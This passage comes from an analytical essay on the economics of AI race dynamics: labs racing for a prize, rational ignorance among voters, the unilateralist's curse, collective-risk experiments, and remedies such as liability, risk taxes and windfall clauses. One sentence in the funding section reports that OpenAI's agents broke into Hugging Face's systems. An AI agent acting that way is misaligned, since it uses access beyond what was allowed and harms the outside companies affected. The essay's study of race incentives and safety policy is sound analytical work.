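Suppose each lab will be worth $1 trillion at the end of the takeoff, and the winner will get another $3 trillion. If each lab has a one-in-three chance of winning, its expected value is $2 trillion. A lab that slows down enough to arrive a month later loses about $5 billion because its money comes later and about $50 billion because its chance of winning falls by 1.7 percentage points, for a total of about $55 billion.

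In return, the delay makes a catastrophe less likely. All three labs benefit equally, but the one that slows down counts only its own benefit. It will accept the delay only if the extra safety is worth $55 billion to itself, and so $165 billion to the three labs together. A rule that delayed all of them by a month would cost each lab only $5 billion, since one of them would still win the prize.

Gan expresses this as a hurdle, the amount by which another month of delay would have to reduce the total hazard before a lab accepted it. For small risks, this is nearly the same as the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule the hurdle is 0.25 percent, but for a racing lab it is 8.25 percent, which has three parts:

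| Part of the hurdle | Size |
|---|---|
| Discounting | 0.25% |
| Neglect of the harm to the other labs | 0.50% |
| The contest for the prize | 7.50% |

A common rule would include the first part too, so that part isn't a conflict between the labs. The other two parts make up the gap between what each lab chooses and what would be best for all three labs, and the contest accounts for 94 percent of that gap.

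It's harder to say how much of the *danger* comes from the contest. Gan's calculations give these results:

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Racing, but each lab counts the harm to the others | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No reward for arriving first | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

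Taking away the reward for arriving first removes 63 of the 69 percentage points that separate racing from a common rule, which is the basis for the earlier statement that the contest causes more than 90 percent of the extra risk. If the labs already counted the harm to each other, taking away the reward would remove only the last 27 points, or 39 percent of the gap. The average of the two shares is 65 percent. The share depends on which cause is removed first because the reward and the labs' disregard for each other's harm reinforce each other. A lab that counts only a third of the benefit of waiting needs three times as much safety to make up for a lost chance at the prize.

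Gan assumes that racing labs spend half their computing power on capability and sets the value of a head start high enough to explain that choice, rather than measuring that value from data. The contest's 7.5 percent is therefore what remains after the other two parts. The 75 percent chance of catastrophe comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the chance is 25 percent instead, the contest's share of the extra risk falls to 69 percent when Gan removes the contest first and 44 percent on average.

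Below about 12 percent, the method stops working, because impatience and neglect of the other labs would alone make the labs race at least that fast. Someone who accepts the AI researchers' median estimates of 5 or 10 percent should be much less confident that the prize is the main problem.

### One careful lab, and the White House Accord

Under the common rule, a lab could gain by secretly speeding up, so a voluntary pledge to go equally slowly would not hold. If only one of the three labs adopted the slow pace, its rivals would cut their research share only from 50 to 35 percent. The chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is 27 percent of the reduction the common rule achieves.

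Others are more hopeful about a single company's example. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* presents the model of speed and safety mentioned earlier, by Wioletta Dziuda and two co-authors. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports their finding that if one firm can convincingly commit to more safety, its competitors should slow down too, and all of them may be better off. The two models' results differ less than they seem to. In Gan's model, rivals also slow down when one lab holds back a great deal, but not by enough to make a common rule unnecessary. When one of three labs slows down only slightly, the other two hardly react, and if the prize were smaller they would speed up.

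Gan also applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement on safety controls that six companies signed in September 2026. Because the Accord doesn't limit speed, each lab still gains as much by hurrying. If the Accord changes nothing else, the racing labs still spend half their computing power on capability, and the chance of catastrophe stays at 75 percent.

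The audits might lead companies to do more safety research. If every lab raised its safety share from 5 to 25 percent, the chance of catastrophe would fall to about 54 percent. The labs would use some of the extra safety to go faster, putting all their remaining computing power into capability and leaving none for customers. With the same safety share and a common limit on speed, the chance would be about 4 percent.

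The audits would still bring a large benefit if they work. A fall from 75 to 54 percent would save about 1.7 billion lives on average if the catastrophe killed everyone. But Gan chose the 25 percent as an illustration, not as a prediction of what the Accord would achieve. The model also can't show whether auditors would catch a dangerous system and persuade a company to hold it back.

### How far the interests agree

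The two papers lead to different conclusions about voluntary restraint mainly because Gan's labs choose their pace once and can't react to each other. A lab that breaks a pledge gets a head start, and its rivals can't retaliate. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, a firm that breaks away can expect its rival to race as well, which may deter it. Gan acknowledges that labs might behave differently if they could observe each other and change their plans. But no firm in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* can win the market permanently. If a real company could do that before its rivals noticed, the threat of retaliation would not deter it.

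The papers also make different assumptions about risk. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, only the leading firm creates risk, and firms can avoid it completely by staying below the threshold. In Gan's model, every lab adds to the risk, and even the slowest pace in the table leaves a 6 percent chance of catastrophe. Real AI development is probably closer to Gan's model, since nobody can yet prove that an advanced system is safe. If so, companies can't reach the right amount of care just by agreeing to stay below a threshold. They have to decide how much delay a reduction in risk is worth, and they may decide differently than other people would.

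Gan's labs do agree with the public in direction. Even while racing, they put only 50 percent of their computing power into capability, though they could put in 95 percent, and fear of a catastrophe is what holds them back. Maya and Walter, from the discussion of how long to wait for AI, can help show how far the labs are from agreement in amount. By Bostrom's rule, each of them should accept another month of delay if it lowers the risk from AI by more than their own chance of dying that month. With the simplified, fixed death rates of that example, 2 percent a year for Maya and 10 percent for Walter, the comparison is:

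| Who decides | Hazard reduction that justifies another month |
|---|---|
| Maya, with a 2% yearly chance of dying | 0.17% |
| The three labs under a common rule | 0.25% |
| Walter, with a 10% yearly chance of dying | 0.9% |
| A racing lab | 8.25% |

A racing lab goes too fast even for Walter, who has more reason to hurry than almost anyone. Real people aged 33 and 79 have lower death rates than Maya and Walter, so they should want even more care. In this model, competing labs still have a private reason for care, but they are far less careful than nearly any selfish person would want. A common rule would lower their hurdle to 0.25 percent a month, which is between Maya's and Walter's. This is partly luck, because the figure comes from a discount rate of 3 percent a year, not from anyone's chance of dying. At a discount rate of 12 percent, which would not be unusual for a risky business,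 the hurdle would be 1 percent a month, and the labs would agree on a pace too fast for both Maya and Walter.

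## Whether people who share a risk study it and act on it

Maya and Walter knew how dangerous AI was and how quickly safety research was reducing the danger. Real people have to spend time finding these things out and then act on what they learn, which usually takes money or effort. Premise 5 assumes they will do both. But even someone with a strong selfish reason to want a risk reduced may have no selfish reason to learn about it.

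### What an hour of study is worth

Suppose Nora lives in a closely divided American state. Two candidates for president disagree about AI, and one of them would lower everyone's risk of dying in a catastrophe by 1 percentage point. At the official value of $10 million per life, that candidate's victory is worth $100,000 to Nora. She doesn't know which candidate it is. An hour of reading would raise her chance of picking the right one from 50 to 60 percent.

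Her choice matters only if her vote decides the election, and even in a close state the chance of that is perhaps 1 in 10 million. The hour is therefore worth

0.1 × 1/10,000,000 × $100,000 = $0.001

or a tenth of a cent. If she values an hour of her time at $30, the reading costs her 30,000 times what she gets from it. Raising the stakes doesn't help much. If the wrong candidate would certainly get her killed and the right one would certainly save her, the hour would be worth 10 cents.

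The idea of *rational ignorance* comes from the economist Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Political Action in a Democracy* (1957). His rule is that people should keep gathering information as long as the next piece improves their decision enough to justify the time and money it takes. Even free information takes time to absorb. He concluded that "it is irrational for most citizens to acquire political information" for voting, and that their ignorance isn't a sign of apathy.

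Downs's book of the same year treats this as another case of free riding, because Nora benefits from a well-informed electorate whether or not she reads anything (passage reprinted in DBx, 2017).

Downs allowed exceptions for people who enjoy knowing about politics, expect a very close election, want to change other people's votes, or want to lobby the government. The last two exceptions can both help and harm AI safety. A company that sells AI chips has a strong reason to study a proposed law on them, but it will tell the public only the facts that help its case. Downs pointed out that such persuaders can mislead people without saying anything false.

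Widespread ignorance might do little harm if people's mistakes cancelled out. Suppose 10,001 voters each have a 51 percent chance of choosing the better policy. If their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time, even though few of the voters know much. But if most of them make the same mistake, the majority will choose the worse policy.

### Beliefs that cost nothing to hold

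The economist Bryan Caplan argued in *The Myth of the Rational Voter* (2007) that voters make the same mistakes as one another. He attributed this to *rational irrationality*, in which people indulge beliefs they would like to be true when being wrong does them little harm. A man who wrongly believes his roof is sound will get wet. But if he votes for a tariff because he wrongly believes it will make everyone rich, his mistake does him no harm, since the country would have the same tariff however he voted.

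Most citizens are in the same position with AI. Each person's belief about the danger has almost no effect on it, so they can believe whatever suits their politics or makes them look clever to their friends. They can overrate the risk as easily as underrate it, for example if their friends admire gloomy forecasts.

Other people have a little more at stake. These are rough selfish values of making the right choice about AI, again at $10 million per life:

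| Who decides | What the choice changes | What the right choice is worth to that person |
|---|---|---|
| A shareholder who might sell | Nothing, since someone else buys the shares | $0 |
| Nora, when she votes | A 1-point risk, if her vote is decisive | 1 cent |
| An engineer at an AI company | A risk of 1 in 100,000 | $100 |
| A chief executive | A 1-point risk | $100,000 |

The shareholder has a small reason to prefer not to know whether her shares are funding a catastrophe. If she became convinced that they were, she might feel obliged to sell them, which would mean giving up her gains without making the world any safer.

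The engineer's case is more troubling. If her work raises the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000, it causes 80,000 deaths on average. Avoiding her own share of that risk is worth $100 to her, far less than she would lose by leaving a well-paid job. She would stay whatever she learned about her work, so learning the truth has almost no selfish value to her either.

The people with the strongest selfish reason to study the danger also gain the most from playing it down. Rational ignorance doesn't apply to a chief executive who can change the risk by a whole percentage point, because a week of hard study is well worth his time. But he may learn that the danger is real and go ahead anyway, like the man in AI Impacts' example who deployed his model to save his career. He may also deceive himself. A sincere belief that his company is the careful one helps him recruit, raise money and feel at ease,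 and it could easily be worth more to him than $100,000.

### Voting for other people's sake

If citizens were as selfish as all this assumes, very few of them would vote, because the trip to the polling station costs more than a cent. Yet about two thirds of eligible Americans voted in 2020. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan (2007) explain this in *Voting as a Rational Choice* by supposing that voters care about other people. The value of voting is then

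p(B + αNb) − c

where p is the chance that the vote is decisive, B is the voter's own benefit if the better side wins, and c is the cost of voting. N is the number of other people affected, b is the average benefit to each of them, and α is how much the voter cares about a stranger compared with herself.

According to Gelman's summary in Naked Capitalism's *Voting is Rational After All* (2008), the chance that a vote is decisive falls roughly in proportion to the number of voters, but the total benefit grows with the population, so the product of the two is about the same in large and small countries.

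The same reasoning applies to Nora's hour of study. It benefits her by a tenth of a cent and each of 340 million Americans by the same amount, or $340,000 in all. If she cares about a stranger only one ten-thousandth as much as about herself, she values the hour's benefits at $34, which is more than the $30 it costs her, so she should study.

This argument is a good reply to anyone who thinks that voting or studying must be foolish because one person is so unlikely to matter, but it depends on the election being close. A post at Crooked Timber (2005) defends the argument but acknowledges that it doesn't explain why people vote when one side is bound to win. In a safe state, where Nora's chance of deciding the election might be 1 in a billion, her hour would be worth 34 cents. If both candidates had the same AI policy, her hour would be worth nothing.

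Caring about others also gets people to vote more reliably than it gets them to study. As Naked Capitalism notes, the benefit that voters expect for society can determine their votes even if they are wrong about it. A generous voter feels as helpful when mistaken as when well informed. Low turnout tends to correct itself because each remaining vote becomes more likely to be decisive, but ignorance doesn't, because people who haven't studied the question still vote.

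Nora's $34 comes almost entirely from her concern for other people. Her own safety still contributes only a tenth of a cent, so this argument gives purely selfish people no reason to study anything.

### Worry and what people do about it

People can worry about AI without knowing the details. In a Pew Research Center survey published in September 2025, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, and 10 percent were more excited than concerned. In a YouGov poll that summer, 43 percent were at least somewhat concerned that AI might end the human race.

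They did much less about it. In the same Pew survey, 62 percent said they interacted with AI at least several times a week. Gallup regularly asks Americans to name the country's most important problem, and in 2025 hardly anyone named AI.

We would expect this from Nora's arithmetic. Telling a pollster that you are worried is easy, while giving up a useful chatbot is a nuisance and protects nobody. But there are other explanations. Many of the people in the Pew survey were probably thinking of lost jobs or fake videos, and someone who is "somewhat concerned" about extinction may think it very unlikely. People also can't easily avoid AI when their employers and search engines use it. The polls are therefore weak evidence that people ignore a danger they believe in.

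The AI company employees who signed the July 2026 statement on slowing down know more about AI than the public does, so their statement is better evidence that people who understand the technology want more caution. It is weaker evidence of what they would give up for it, since they could sign and go on with their work.

Opinions that require little effort can still matter because politicians take them into account. A voter who is already going to the polls needs no extra effort to favour the candidate who promises stricter rules for AI. If enough voters do so, companies may face limits that no customer would have imposed by giving up a chatbot, but the voters will have chosen those limits without studying them.

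### When the most optimistic developer decides for everyone

Developers who study the risk carefully and want only what is best for humanity could still release dangerous systems too often. In 2016 Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when several people can each take an action that affects everyone, and each acts on their own judgement. Usually at least one of them will be too optimistic, and that person can act even if all the others hold back.

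Suppose five labs can build the same system, which is as likely to be dangerous as safe. Each lab runs its own test, which gives the right answer 90 percent of the time. A lab that gets a good result can be 90 percent sure the system is safe, which we assume is enough for it to release the system. If the system is dangerous, a single lab would release it 10 percent of the time. With five labs, the chance that at least one gets a false good result is 41 percent.

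The labs in this example all want the same thing, and none is selfish or reckless. Their mistake is to ignore the evidence in the other labs' choice not to act. If a lab gets a good result but learns that the other four got bad ones, the chance that the system is safe is about 1 in 730. A lab about to act alone should ask why no other lab has acted. Bostrom and his co-authors recommend that people in this position give weight to the group's judgement, even when their own evidence points the other way.

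The obvious remedy is to let any lab veto the release, but a veto creates the reverse problem. Now the most pessimistic lab decides for everyone:

| Who can decide | Chance that a dangerous system is released | Chance that a safe system is blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab can release it | 41% | 1 in 100,000 |
| A majority must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any lab can block it | 1 in 100,000 | 41% |

Blocking a safe system can also lead to deaths, including Walter's if the system could have cured him. A majority vote leads to far fewer mistakes overall than either of the other rules, but the best rule depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. With these numbers, a veto is better than a majority vote if releasing a dangerous system would be more than about 47 times as bad as blocking a safe one. That seems likely if the danger is extinction and a veto means another year of tests, but it's less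 clear if a veto means nobody ever gets the system.

The example exaggerates both problems by assuming that the labs' errors are independent. Real labs read the same papers and use similar tests. If they all ran the same test, the chance of releasing a dangerous system would be 10 percent under every rule. Voting would then make no difference, and improving the test would help more than improving the rule.

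### Experiments in which everyone can lose

Researchers use games played for money to study how people respond to a shared risk, since they can't expose them to a real catastrophe. Manfred Milinski and colleagues (2008), in *The Collective-Risk Social Dilemma and the Prevention of Simulated Dangerous Climate Change*, divided students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, a student could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common account. If the group collected €120, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it fell short, everyone risked losing all of what they had left. The students couldn't talk, but after each round they saw what the others had given.

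A fair share was €20. This is what a student could expect to take home, next to what the groups did:

| Chance of losing everything if the group falls short | Everyone gives €20 | Nobody gives anything | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

When the risk was 10 percent, it made sense for the groups to miss the target, because reaching it cost more than the expected loss it would prevent. Surprisingly, half the groups also fell short when the risk was 90 percent, even though every student knew that success was worth five times as much as doing nothing. As in the stag hunt, a student who doubts that the others will contribute has a reason to hold back, since any money paid in is wasted if the group misses the target.

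Communication might help a group avoid a shared loss. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), 400 students played a game in groups of ten. Before playing, they could propose a group target and pledge a contribution, both non-binding. Each student could buy up to ten chips for the group at 10 cents each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every chip paid 5 cents to each member. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15.

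Some groups of students knew the exact loss and the exact number of chips needed. Others knew only a range for the loss (€10 to €20), for the number of chips (100 to 200), or for both. A spinning wheel determined the unknown figures after the students had paid.

| What the students didn't know | Average number of chips bought | Groups that avoided the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 151 | 8 of 10 |
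| The size of the loss | 156 | 10 of 10 |
| The number of chips needed | 77 | 0 of 10 |
| Both | 80 | 0 of 10 |

Cooperation collapsed when students didn't know how many chips the group needed to prevent the catastrophe, but not knowing how bad it would be made no significant difference. This is because an uncertain threshold leaves each student with little reason to buy expensive chips. When the group needs exactly 150 chips and the others have bought 135, a student's own 15 chips cost her €6 and save her €15. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each extra chip in that range lowers the chance of a catastrophe by only 1 percentage point, which is worth 15 cents to her, and pays her another 5 cents. An expensive chip therefore costs her €1 and returns 20 cents, though it brings the group €2.

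Students were also less likely to keep their pledges when they did not know the threshold. When they knew it, 98 percent gave at least what they had pledged. When they knew only the size of the loss, they proposed higher targets and pledged slightly more, about 16 chips each, but 82 percent gave less than they had pledged and the average contribution was under 8 chips. In a questionnaire, students described their proposals as a way to get the others to contribute.

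AI developers are in the less fortunate position, because nobody knows how capable a misaligned system has to be before it can escape control. The hopeful results about two firms that pace themselves at a safety threshold assumed that both could see it. Better science could help, but it would have to narrow the uncertainty a great deal. In this game, a selfish student would buy the expensive chips only if the possible thresholds lay within a range of about 16 chips, instead of 100. Even a vague warning is better than none. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reports that groups facing an uncertain threshold cooperate more than groups with no threshold, though often not enough to stay safe.

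*Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* reports that players in another game about a shared loss did better when they could tell each other how they felt and what they expected. Communication helped cooperative players keep contributing after the group had fallen behind, but it didn't change the behavior of committed free riders. If AI is similar, encouraging people who already care about the danger may achieve more than arguing with those who don't.

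Conditions in all these games are more favorable to the coincidence claim than conditions in real life. Only the players making the decisions can lose, so they have no losses to outsiders to ignore. There is no prize for being first, and the experimenters explain the danger to everyone in advance.

### A race between two players

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired people online and asked each to play a company in a technological race for a prize. In every round, a player chose Safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved it one and a half steps and paid more right away. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player in front at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

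Unsafe choices could cost the winner everything. The chance of this setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent. The researchers expected people to be more careful at 90 percent than at 60. Across the 338 players they analysed, the shares of Unsafe choices after the first round were:

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
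| 10% | 64% |
| 60% | 56% |
| 90% | 56% |

The difference between 60 and 90 percent was far too small to be statistically significant. The drop from 64 to 56 percent is harder to interpret because Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent version later, and a much larger share of its players came from South Africa. Once they allowed for such differences between the players, the drop was no longer statistically significant. A player's taste for gambling, measured beforehand, didn't predict Unsafe choices either.

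The rival's behaviour was a much better predictor. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just done so. The title's claim about falling behind has weaker support. After rounds in which both players had been safe, those who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe, but the pattern disappeared or reversed after other rounds. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns by exploring the data after their original predictions had failed, and they warn against treating them as proof of cause and effect.

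The rules gave players a strong incentive to take a small risk. Two players who were safe for all nine rounds would tie and get 59 points each. If one of them chose Unsafe once, that player would win outright. Even with a maximum risk of 90 percent, that single choice would carry only a 10 percent chance of a setback, and the player could expect about 99 points. People may therefore have fully understood the risk and still had good reason to take some of it.

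The experiment is less informative about a shared catastrophe, because the setback hits only the winner. A careful player who loses keeps the earnings from each round, even if the rival's technology fails. In a real AI catastrophe, that player would die too, so there would be less reward for being careful alone. But a player who expects to lose this race can be careless without risk, whereas if the danger were shared, each company's carelessness would add to the danger it faced itself. A shared setback could therefore have made people either more or less careful.

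In *Humans Are More Diverse*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) had language models play the same game. Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 33 percent for Claude Opus 5, 54 percent for GPT-5.4-nano and 83 percent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. People also differed from one another much more than copies of most of the models did.

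A low rate of Unsafe choices doesn't show that a model understood the danger. Pham and colleagues tested comprehension in a different model, the small and older Qwen2.5-7B, which recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time but worked out expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent of the time. The models' caution also depended heavily on their instructions. When the prompt described a company's executive as fond of risk instead of averse to it, the models tested this way chose Unsafe 50 to 98 percentage points more often. As in the experiment with people, only the winner could suffer a setback, so the models never had to weigh a harm to everyone.

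## Ways to bring private reasons up to the collective reason

Self-interested people may do too little to check an AI's goals for five reasons. They can benefit from safety that others pay for, other people bear most of the harm, a rival may not wait, the winner gets a huge prize, and studying the question takes time that nobody pays for. A remedy for one problem may do nothing about the others. For example, a subsidy for safety research won't give a company reason to believe that its rival will wait, and an agreement between rivals won't protect people outside it.

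### What people spend on AI safety now

The main foundations and other private donors gave about $550 million to AI safety in 2025 and expected to give about $1.8 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, accounts for $400 million of the 2025 total and $1 billion of the 2026 total. Both totals are rough because some of the amounts are guesses from public records, and money that one funder passes on through another is counted twice.

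Governments pay for safety institutes, which test AI models and support research. Britain's AI Security Institute, one of the largest, has received about £66 million a year, and Canada promised its own institute C$50 million over five years. Any worldwide total would be a guess, because governments also pay for this kind of work through university, defence and cybersecurity budgets.

AI companies seldom publish what they spend on safety. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, the columnist Parmy Olson (2026) made a rough estimate from their staffing and wrote that the people who focus on safety "might fit on a single transatlantic flight". A headcount leaves out computing power, which may cost more than the researchers who use it. The 5 percent of computing power that went to safety in the model of three racing labs was an assumption.

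For total investment in AI, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI investment ticker* adds up venture funding and the capital spending of four large companies:

| | 2025 | 2026 | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grants for AI safety | $0.55 billion | $1.8 billion expected | Grants from the main private funders |
| Private funding of AI companies | $211 billion | $488 billion from January to September | Investors' money worldwide, partly estimated |
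| Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta | $376 billion | $497 billion from January to September | All their capital spending, whether or not it was for AI |

In 2025, grants for AI safety came to about one dollar for every $1,000 of investment. If the last quarter of 2026 matches the third, the 2026 figure will be about one dollar for every $700. The investment totals may count some dollars twice, since AI companies use investors' money to rent data centres that the four large companies build. Times of Oman's *AI infrastructure investment seen surging to $769bn in 2026* (2026) gives a lower total, which would make the 2026 figure one dollar for every $430.

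*Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) describes what the company told investors before its share sale. One percent of $567 billion would be about three times what all the private funders expected to give in 2026.

These ratios don't prove that safety spending is too low, because the amount of checking needed per dollar of chips can vary. By most of Jones's estimates, selfish citizens should want far more safety spending than there is now. But Shulman and Thornley's cautious list included at most $10 billion for AI over a decade, or $1 billion a year, and private donors alone were on course to exceed that rate in 2026.

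Donations could soon grow much faster. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the head of Coefficient Giving expects new AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy, across all causes, if Anthropic and OpenAI go public. But Stan points out that independent scrutiny of AI would then depend on the value of AI companies. Redwood Research, which runs on a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving, helped investigate OpenAI's agents after they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If AI shares collapsed, the money for such investigations could disappear while the AI systems stayed in use.

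Public and charitable money does the most good when it funds work that companies have little reason to fund themselves, such as developing methods that rivals can copy or asking whether a goal is good for people who aren't customers.

Safety research also needs computing power, which a lab has to take from something else. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) compares taking it from customers with taking it from research on more capable models. Taking it from customers does not change when new capabilities arrive. In the baseline case, this shift lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent, or from 25 to 14 percent if the initial danger is smaller. The lab does most of the extra safety work early, because the findings then protect every later model. Customers, however, get slower or scarcer service. The result also depends on a regulator who can hold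 the lab to the plan, since the racing labs in Gan's other model used part of any extra safety to go faster.

### Making free riders pay

Taxes are the simplest remedy for free riding, but public and private money may replace each other. The country of 340 million people in the earlier example wanted $104 billion of safety, whoever paid for it. If foundations gave $10 billion, its government would spend only $94 billion, and nobody would be safer. This isn't much of a worry today, because no government spends anything close to what the value of its citizens' lives would justify.

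A subsidy leaves the work to the company and pays part of the cost. Ada stopped after two weeks of checking because a third week would cost her $8,000 and save her only $5,000. If the government paid 40 percent, the third week would cost her $4,800, so she would do it. A fourth week would save her only $2,500, so she would stop at three weeks, the best number for her and Ben together.

The subsidy would cost taxpayers $9,600, and $6,400 of that would pay for two weeks of work she would have done anyway. A real company could also describe ordinary product testing as safety work to get the money, and officials would have trouble telling the difference.

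Neither remedy works between countries, since no world government can tax them. An *assurance contract* might work. Each party promises to pay only if enough others make the same promise.

The research project costs $20 billion and would be worth $7 billion to each of ten countries, so none of them would fund it alone. But each could sign a contract to pay $2 billion only if all ten sign. If the other nine have signed, a country that signs pays $2 billion and gets $7 billion, a gain of $5 billion, while a country that refuses gets nothing because the project fails. If any other country refuses, signing costs nothing. So signing is never worse than refusing, and it is better when everyone else has signed.

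This can still fail. A country that expects two others to refuse has no reason to sign, because its signature would change nothing. The economist Alexander Tabarrok suggested in 1998 that if the contract falls through, a sponsor could pay those who signed. If the sponsor promised each signatory $100 million in that case, signing would be better than refusing whatever the others did. All ten should then sign, so the sponsor would pay nothing.

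A contract that needs every signature also lets any country hold out for a smaller share. Suppose instead that eight signatures are enough and each signatory pays $2.5 billion. These are one country's gains, in billions of dollars:

| Other countries that sign | This country signs | This country refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Six or fewer | 0 | 0 |
| Exactly seven | +4.5 | 0 |
| Eight or nine | +4.5 | +7 |

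Free riding is now possible again. If at least seven others will sign, this country should join only if it sees more than a 36 percent chance that exactly seven will, in which case its own signature would decide the outcome. The project can still go ahead with eight countries paying and two benefiting without paying, but each country would prefer to be one of those two.

Each signature has a fair chance of being decisive in a contract among ten countries but almost no chance in one among 340 million citizens, so a contract among citizens would fail for the same reason that donations do. A contract among AI companies could end free riding but would still fund only as much safety as the companies wanted for themselves.

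### Charging for harm to others

In 2018 Microsoft asked for regulation of facial recognition, a technology it was selling. Askell and colleagues use the case to explain why a company may want rules for its own industry. Safeguards against misuse cost money, and a company gets little in return for them if victims can't sue and no law requires its competitors to pay for the same safeguards.

Ordinary lawsuits help with small accidents, but a bankrupt company can't pay for a huge one. The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that when a small accident occurs, courts also charge the company for the risk of a large one. Suppose careless testing has a 10 percent chance of doing $100 million in damage and, separately, a 1-in-1,000 chance of doing $500 billion. The second danger costs the public $500 million on average. To make the company bear that full cost, a court would have to add $5 billion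 to the damages each time the small accident happened. A company worth $20 billion could pay this, so it would have a reason to test more carefully.

The court would have to estimate the chance of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts might disagree about it by a factor of 100. In the United States, the method would also face a constitutional problem, because the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely be ten or more times the actual damages, and in this example they would be 50 times as large. The method also does nothing if the first serious accident is the catastrophe.

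Compulsory insurance makes a company pay for the risk of an accident in advance. An insurer that had to cover a 2 percent chance of a $500 billion accident would charge at least $10 billion. If a $1 billion precaution halved the chance, the premium would fall by about $5 billion, and the company would take the precaution to save money. The insurer would also have its own reason to inspect the company's work.

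But insurers don't have $500 billion to pay out for one accident. American nuclear plants face a similar problem. The law makes each plant buy about $500 million of private insurance and join an industry pool of roughly $16 billion, and it limits what the industry owes beyond that. Insurers would also leave human extinction out of the premium, because nobody would be left to file a claim.

A tax on risk avoids this gap because the company pays before anything goes wrong. If Ada owed $1,000 for each percentage point of risk to Ben, a third week of checking would save her $5,000 in tax and $5,000 in her own expected losses. She would check for a third week but not a fourth.

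The tax on an AI that might kill everyone would be enormous. At $10 million per life, a company would owe $800 billion for a release that added a 1-in-100,000 chance of extinction, eight times what the successful company in the earlier example expected to keep. The company would cancel the release unless it could prove the risk was far smaller. Nobody can measure such risks that precisely, so a government would probably have to tax something it can measure, such as computing power. That would slow development, but a company that examines its system's goals would owe as much as one that doesn't.

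### Reassuring a rival

Askell and colleagues list five conditions that make it easier for competitors to be careful together: they trust each other, gain a lot if everyone cooperates, lose little if a rival lets them down, gain little by letting a rival down, and all suffer if nobody cooperates. The coincidence claim relies almost entirely on the last condition, so a remedy for fear has to supply the other four.

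Verification helps companies trust each other and limits what a careful company can lose, because that company learns quickly if its rival has sped up. Some of the access needed for verification already exists. GigaLaw's *Google, Microsoft, xAI to Share Model AI Programs with White House* reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation assess early versions of their models before release.

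But this mostly reassures the government. A rival learns nothing unless someone tells it what the evaluators found or at least how they test. In *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), a group of AI policy advocates urged President Trump to publish the voluntary framework for reviewing advanced models that supports his June executive order, and objected that the process was confidential.

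Companies have an understandable reason to prefer secrecy. An evaluator who sees an unreleased model may also see how the company built it, and the company could lose its lead if that information leaked. Evaluators could reveal less by reporting only whether a rival has passed an agreed level of capability.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* explores the opposite approach. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, so none would gain by hurrying. Each lab's research would also make every lab's models more dangerous, including its own, so that lab would bear all the extra risk to the industry. In the model, the labs slow down to the pace of the common rule without being forced to. In practice, labs would publish late and withhold some findings. Foreign rivals and people who wanted to misuse the findings would read the rest.

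A *conditional commitment* is a promise to be careful if others are. It works like an assurance contract, except that companies pledge time instead of money. In the earlier stag hunt, a company that was careful alone got −3, and two companies that both rushed got −2 each. If a company's promise binds it only when its rival makes the same promise, the worst it can get is −2, so it loses nothing by making the promise.

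Anthropic has taken roughly this position. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the company's filing to mean that it will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow frontier development only if the whole industry does. This is reasonable for a company in a stag hunt, but a company that never wanted to slow down might say the same thing, because the promise requires nothing of it as long as one rival refuses. A commitment that took effect in steps, with a short delay once two rivals had joined and a longer one once five had, would be a better test of sincerity.

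### Sharing the prize

AI companies would have less reason to hurry if the winner of the race kept less of the profits. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a *windfall clause*, a promise by AI companies to give away much of their profits if those profits become extremely large. Signing costs a company little at the time, because such profits are unlikely.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, add the promise to Armstrong and colleagues' model of teams that trade safety for speed. If the winner gives away a share τ of the prize, and each team values a donated dollar at v times a dollar of its own, enmity between the teams shrinks to this fraction of its former level:

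(1 − τ)/(1 − τ + τv)

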